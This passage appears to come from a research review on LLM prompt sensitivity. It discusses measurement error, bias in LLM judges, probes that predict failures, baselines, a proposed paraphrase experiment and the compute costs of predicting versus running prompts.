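*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the variation from wording and from sampling separately for every model and question. The researchers calculated one standard deviation over ten random seeds with the wording fixed, and another over 30 prompt variants with the temperature at 0. When refusals left fewer than two valid answers, they marked the variation between seeds as undefined, because constant refusal could otherwise be mistaken for stability.

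Averaging over repeated answers does not remove errors built into the scoring. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging over more items, wordings and repetitions shrinks the random parts of the error, but the effect of the choice of scoring method shrinks only if researchers also vary the method. For example, if a judge favours long answers, a wording that leads to long answers will score well however many times the model answers.

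The choice of judge can affect how sensitive a model appears to be to the prompt template. Hua and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of science questions with 12 templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own. For the other six models, the two judges produced similar figures. Careful rule-based scoring can also work well. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions, sensitivity to the template was about as low as with a language model as judge.

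A judge's scores may also depend only weakly on the text. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that models from seven providers gave to the same texts. Averaged over the qualities measured, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between texts that the models agreed on. This figure understates how well one judge can rank wordings, because part of the remaining variation comes from some models scoring everything higher than others do, which doesn't change the ranking.

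Some wording effects survive these checks. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of genes and two similar prompts asking for a ranked list of 20. Some models returned nearly the same genes for both prompts, while others returned lists that barely overlapped. These differences remained even when each prompt produced very stable lists over repeated runs, so sampling can't explain them. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, though, which may have changed how some models interpreted the task.

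In Hua and colleagues' study, people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions under the 12 templates. Only 52% of the questions received the same verdict under every template, compared with 86% on an easier science test. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. Templates seem to matter most when a question is near the limit of what the model can do.

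### Failures decided while the model is answering

A model may also go wrong at a point that can't be predicted from the prompt. Bulut found evidence of this by stopping two small models partway through their reasoning on mathematics problems and letting them continue several times from the same point. In 148 cases, the first four continuations had mixed results, so Bulut ran four more. In 55 of these cases (37%), three to five of the eight continuations succeeded, so the outcome was still uncertain even with the prompt and earlier reasoning fixed.

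This uncertainty limits how well anyone can predict a single run, but some wordings can still cause errors more often than others. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may not encode that difference, because the model has not yet done the reasoning. A wording may cause an error only through a phrase that the model writes 200 tokens later.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but this difficulty remains. Each wording then has a nearly fixed outcome, although Haase and colleagues note that the hardware can still introduce small variations. If two continuations are almost equally probable, a trivial change of wording can determine which one the model produces. The scores would be reliable, but predicting them might require most of the computation that produces the answer.

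The evidence from longer reasoning is mixed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the linear probe did worse on mathematics as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more, as expected if more of the outcome depended on the reasoning. At high reasoning, however, a non-linear probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear one, so the hidden states may have kept much of the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. But the non-linear probe was worse at predicting success rates on competition questions at high reasoning, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.40 for the linear one.

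Researchers could measure when failures become predictable by giving a predictor the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the answer. If the predictor can't rank wordings from the prompt alone but can after 100 tokens, a short trial run would be a better way to choose among them than any pre-execution signal.

### Baselines that a new signal has to beat

A signal that predicts well by itself may add nothing to what simpler measures already provide. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this for errors in finished answers. Hidden states detected errors well, and on multiple-choice questions they added something to a baseline that combined several measures of the model's output, but on the other kind of task they added little. Removing measures from the baseline could make the hidden states appear more valuable, even though the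 predictor that used both became worse.

For pooled results, the baseline should use everything known about the query before the model answers. Bulut's baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, counts of the question's characters, words and symbols, and the model's identity. It predicted whether a run would succeed with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85, but the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. In another dataset, of 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of a problem's other attempts alone gave an AUROC of 0.873.

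When a test compares wordings of the same query, the relevant baselines are properties that differ between wordings, such as length, vocabulary and similarity to the original. If one of these baselines predicted well, it would be useful as a predictor itself, since counting words, for example, takes almost no compute.

A strong baseline can also hide a useful signal in pooled results. Kirin found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. A researcher who looked only at the pooled gain could discard a signal useful for comparing wordings.

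All these comparisons need test queries that are new to the predictor, so that it can't rely on other wordings of them.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would need many queries, several paraphrases of each and repeated answers to every paraphrase. One possible design has 2,000 queries for training and 200 for testing, with eleven wordings each:

1. Choose queries that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes not, because a query it always fails has no worst wording. Romanou and colleagues found that wording and chance together accounted for over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, so these benchmarks would be a reasonable source.
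2. Have people check that the paraphrases keep the meaning. Hold the answer format, the supplied information and the scoring method constant, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends.
3. Collect two answers per wording for the training queries and 40 per wording for the test queries.
4. Score every answer against a reference. Show the judge the original question each time, so that the paraphrase itself can't influence the score.
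5. Train the predictors and the baselines, fix every choice of layer, setting and measure, and then run them once on the test queries.

Testing needs more answers to each wording than training does. In training, noise tends to average out over thousands of queries, so adding queries usually helps more than adding answers. In testing, the researchers need to know which wording of each query is worst, and two answers aren't enough to tell. Bulut points out that even with four attempts, a wording with a true success rate of 50% has a 31% chance of succeeding at least three times.

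The researchers should also split the 40 test answers in half, using the first 20 to identify the worst wording and the other 20 to measure how bad it is. Using the same answers for both would exaggerate how bad it is. The correlation between the two halves would also help estimate the reliability, and so the best result any predictor could achieve. In the example with success rates of 60% and 40%, even all 40 answers would have a reliability of only 0.63.

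A simple control would be to submit the original wording of some queries eleven times, as if each submission were a different paraphrase. This would show how much of the gap between the best and worst wordings is due to chance. If the lowest of the eleven scores is nearly as far below the average as the worst paraphrase usually is, wording matters much less than the gap suggests.

The main results would be the share of pairs ranked correctly within queries and the score of the flagged wording on fresh answers. With 200 test queries, chance would move the share of correctly ranked pairs by about 0.8 percentage points, so the test could reliably detect a predictor that ranks 52.3% of pairs correctly. That corresponds to a correlation of only 0.07.

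Repeating the test on several models would show how far the worst wording depends on the model. Researchers could train a predictor on one model's scores and test it on another's. If it did equally well on both, it would have learned something general about the text, but a predictor that worked only on the first model would need retraining whenever the model changed.

### The cost of predicting and the cost of running

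The alternative to using a predictor is to run all the paraphrases and grade the answers. Suppose a system writes ten paraphrases of a 40-token prompt, and the model's answers are 400 tokens long. Writing the paraphrases takes 400 tokens, and processing all eleven wordings takes 440. If a predictor then picks one wording to answer, the total is 1,240 tokens. Answering all eleven takes 5,240 in total, about four times as many, before any grading. With 4,000-token answers, which are common for reasoning models, answering all eleven takes about nine times as many tokens as using the predictor.

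The test described above would use 132,000 answers. If each later use of the predictor avoids ten answers, it would save that many after 13,200 queries. A company with millions of users could handle that many queries within hours. A researcher with a few hundred queries would do better to run the paraphrases.

This comparison assumes that the predictor is as good as running the paraphrases, which depends on how noisy the answers are. A single graded answer is itself an imperfect guide to a wording's quality, with a correlation of $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of one answer. A signal whose correlation with true quality is $c$ is therefore worth

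$$k=\frac{c^2(1-R)}{R(1-c^2)}$$

graded answers per wording. For $c=0.3$ and $R=0.5$, this is 0.1, so running each wording once is far more informative than the signal. For $R=0.04$, as in the example with success rates of 60% and 40%, it is 2.4, and the signal is more informative than two graded runs of every wording. Even a weak pre-execution signal could therefore be valuable where answers to the same prompt vary a lot.

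A user who runs the paraphrases without a reference answer would get eleven responses and no scores. They could choose the answer that most of the paraphrases produce, which works for short factual answers but is harder for an essay or an exercise plan. A predictor trained on graded queries would not need a reference answer for a new query, as long as what it learned generalized to that kind of request.
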